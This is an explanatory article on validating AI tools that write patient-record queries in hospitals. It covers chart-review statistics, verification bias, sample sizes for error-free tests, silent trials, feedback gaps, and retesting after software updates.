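Suppose a query over a hospital's 10,000 patients returns 200 as having some condition. Clinicians then read random samples of charts from the patients it returned and from those it left out.

| Group | Patients | Charts read | Have the condition | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 200 | 100 | 90 | 180 |
| Not returned | 9,800 | 500 | 5 | 98 |

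Precision is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%. Recall is 180 ÷ (180 + 98), or about 65%. A team that read only the returned charts could measure precision but would not find the 98 patients the query missed.

A team that reads both samples can still get recall wrong by adding them together. The team read half of the returned charts but only about 5% of the others, so each missed patient in the sample represents almost 20 in the hospital. The samples contain 95 patients with the condition, and the query returned 90 of them, but the resulting recall of 95% is too high because it ignores this difference in sampling. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, call this verification bias and provide a free calculator that corrects for it. In their example, the correction lowers recall from 94.2% to 62.0%.

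Five missed patients are also too few for a precise estimate. The true number missed could be from about 30 to 230, so recall could be between 44% and 86%. If the team had read only 100 of the unreturned charts, it would have had more than a one in three chance of finding no missed patients and reporting a recall of 100%.

A precise list of patients can still miss many real cases, as definitions of polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder, show. *Characterizing the Clinical and Genetic Spectrum of Polycystic Ovary Syndrome* reports that a strict definition returned 8,340 patients with 98% precision, and a broad one returned 41,205 with 30% precision. These figures imply about 8,200 real cases on the strict list and 12,400 on the broad one, so the strict list probably missed at least a third of the real cases, although each precision figure comes from only 50 charts.

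Liu, Bustamante and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy for validation of variables derived from large-scale electronic health record*, data, give a formula for how many charts to read. The team chooses the accuracy it expects, p, and the lowest it would accept, p₀:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ (p − p₀)²

If the team expects 95% and would accept 90%, it needs 73 charts from the returned group and 73 from the rest. With 73 charts, a definition with a true precision of 95% would meet the precision target only about half the time, although according to the paper, a definition as accurate as expected has a 95% chance of passing. A larger sample would therefore be wise.

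Liu and colleagues tried the method on a definition of a normal colonoscopy, using records of 1.8 million US veterans. Reviewers read 100 charts from the veterans classed as normal and 100 from the rest, and found 97 correct in each group, which gave a recall of 96%. The method worked well here because the definition classed 45% of the veterans as normal, so the two groups were similar in size. In the 10,000-patient example, the query was right about 99% of the patients it left out, but recall was only 65% because that group was 49 times as large as the group it returned. For a rare condition, accepting 90% accuracy in the unreturned group could mean missing most of the patients who have it.

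The method also requires the team to set its targets before reading any charts, which keeps the team from stopping as soon as the results look good. Reviewers should not know whether the query returned the patient whose chart they are reading.

Charts don't always show clearly whether a patient has a disease. ACDIS's *Patient records with pneumonia have high rates of uncertainty, study shows* describes an analysis of 317,000 pneumonia hospitalizations among US veterans. The initial and discharge diagnoses disagreed in 57% of them, and clinicians expressed uncertainty in 49% of the discharge notes. A hospital could learn how far to rely on its reviewers' judgments by having two people independently read some of the same charts.

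### How many test questions are enough?

Chart review can validate a definition that staff will reuse, but a model may write a new definition for every question. Testing the model therefore requires many questions with known answers, and even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate:

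(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Drug safety specialists use this "rule of three" to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. By the same rule, a hospital needs about 300 questions answered without a mistake to rule out an error rate above 1%. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect score on 51 questions in Microsoft's test is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. A perfect score on 30 questions, the number that gave the UCSF study its wide confidence interval, would only rule out error rates above about 10%.

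One mistake in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need about 475 questions in total, with no further mistakes, to get back to 1%. This standard is demanding because even a tool that errs once in 500 questions would make at least one mistake in a 300-question test about 45% of the time. If developers correct the tool after a mistake, they need new questions to test the correction, because the old ones influenced it.

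The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent and resemble those that staff will ask. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 different questions, because a model that misreads one version will probably misread the others. The marking also has to be strict, because a test that accepts any plausible result would count silent errors as correct answers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

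### From test questions to a silent trial

A hospital can take its test questions from requests that staff have already sent to its analysts. An analyst should write each reference query without seeing the model's version, which could influence how the analyst reads the question. If two analysts' queries give different answers, the question is probably ambiguous. At Northwestern's 8 to 12 hours per request, 300 reference queries would take 2,400 to 3,600 hours. The work could take less time than that, because many test questions would be simpler than a research request and some old queries could be reused.

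There seems to be no published guidance on this stage specifically for query-writing tools. The closest precedent is Stanford's testing of ChatEHR, a system that gives language models access to patients' records, described in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026). For each new fixed task, such as screening patients for hospice care, the team builds a test set of records with answers that clinicians have agreed on. The team found that no set of benchmarks could cover everything users would ask in the open chat window. *Unlocking Practice Patterns at Scale* (Bernard, Declan and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians and data specialists can build and validate cohort queries together in SlicerDicer.

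Once the tool has passed these questions and clinicians have reviewed the charts behind its main definitions, the hospital can run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this as testing a model in its intended clinical setting without affecting patient care. Analysts would answer requests as usual while the tool answered the same requests in the background, and the team would compare the answers. The comparison could reveal problems that old test data would not, such as a table that updates late or a new drug missing from a concept set.

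Hospitals have already run such trials with other kinds of AI. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS trial in which radiologists could not see the software's output. The trial's findings were used to prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* says that in US projects, an ethics board must decide whether the system is a medical device even at this stage.

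A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would notice a wrong answer, because they don't see the tool's answers during the trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore recommends following a silent trial with studies of how clinicians use the tool, including automation bias. Hospitals also have little agreed guidance on how to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how teams conduct them and measure success.

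Regulatory authorization is a poor substitute for this work. Only 2.5% of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices had links to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

### Why voluntary feedback isn't enough

A hospital might use reports from users to find wrong answers after launch. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, collected users' ratings of an assistant that answers questions about one patient's chart. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, report that 28 physicians used it for an initial month and rated 47 of 815 responses (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively.

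The hospital then offered the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over about five months, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it but left only 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of its responses. Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were unusually engaged, and that busy clinicians have little reason to rate an answer that seems good enough. Ratings are therefore likely to miss silent errors, because answers containing them usually seem good enough.

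The ratings were also hard to interpret. In the pilot, one user rated an answer positively while commenting that it had transcribed a surgical protocol inaccurately. The most common reason for a negative rating was an omission, which users can report only if they know what is missing. Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing a systematic sample of conversations and using other models to look for unsafe answers.

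Stanford already reviews a sample of ChatEHR conversations. About 5% of users give feedback, and two-thirds of it is positive. Shah and colleagues also compared the summaries in 10% of the conversations from the first three months after launch with the patients' records. The 719 summaries contained an average of 2.33 claims each that the record contradicted or did not support. A 10% sample in Brussels would have covered about 1,490 conversations, almost eight times the number of ratings.

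A hospital with a query-writing tool could have an analyst independently answer a random sample of questions each month. With 60 questions, the analyst would have a 95% chance of seeing any fault that affects 5% of answers at least once. The same chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of answers would require about 300 questions, the same number as in the error-free test.

### Retesting after a change

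A correct query can become wrong after a software update. Software that gives clinicians alerts and reminders has had this problem for years. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* reports that nearly all health systems have had such software malfunction, for reasons that include updates and changes in data fields or codes. It also reports that the underlying weaknesses often go unnoticed. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving the way patients take a drug, such as by mouth or by injection. Some produced false alerts, while others suppressed alerts that clinicians needed.

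Stanford reruns a task's test set whenever the supplier updates or retires the model used for that task. The team also periodically re-extracts some of the test patients' records and compares them with the stored copies, which can reveal a change in the data even if the model is the same. This comparison could catch a change like the one in MIMIC-IV 3.0, which altered the code numbers of some laboratory tests.

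In Brussels, the team tests a new model on medical exam questions and internal tasks. Selected physicians then use it in their work for a fixed period before the hospital releases or rejects it. Practice elsewhere is harder to assess. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of published research, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use.

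### Matching the testing to the use

Few hospitals would have the resources to do all of this for every question, and a rough count doesn't need it. The table shows one way testing could increase with the consequences of an error. Each row adds to the tests in the rows above it.

| Use | Metformin example | Testing before use | Check on each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory count | About how many patients take metformin? | Staff questions with reference queries; automated pre-run checks | Compare with a known figure |
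| Audit | What share had an eGFR test this year? | Chart review of returned and unreturned patients | An analyst reads the query and the charts at the edges |
| Recall list | Who takes metformin and has a latest eGFR below 30? | A larger sample of unreturned patients; a silent trial | A clinician opens each listed record |
| Bedside answer | Is it safe for this patient to stay on metformin? | About 300 error-free questions of the same kind; a study of whether clinicians notice errors | The clinician sees the dated results and prescriptions behind the answer |

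An exploratory count can be somewhat wrong without harming anyone if nobody uses it for a decision. If a manager later wants to put the number in a budget, the query needs the same tests as one written for an audit.

An audit usually reports a rate, so the query has to find the right patients for both the numerator and the denominator. Differences in record-keeping can also distort comparisons between clinics. If one clinic records outside blood tests and another doesn't, the second will appear to test fewer of its patients.

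For a recall list, missing a patient is usually worse than including one by mistake, so the query should be broad. The Stanford team, for example, designed its screen for infections after surgery to miss few of them, and expects trained reviewers to confirm only about 10% of the cases it flags. The same approach would suit the metformin list if staff have time to open every record on it, but the hospital would still need the larger sample of unreturned records to estimate how many patients the query missed.

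Bedside answers need the strictest testing because a doctor may act on one within minutes. Advice is riskier than a simple eGFR lookup, as *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* shows in its study of a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). In 67 cases, the harmful recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes. The tool also helped remove risks from clinicians' original notes in 118 cases, so the study doesn't show that it did more harm than good. The tool's invented statements most often came from misreading abbreviations or drug names, much as ClinQueryAgent misread PERT as pertuzumab.
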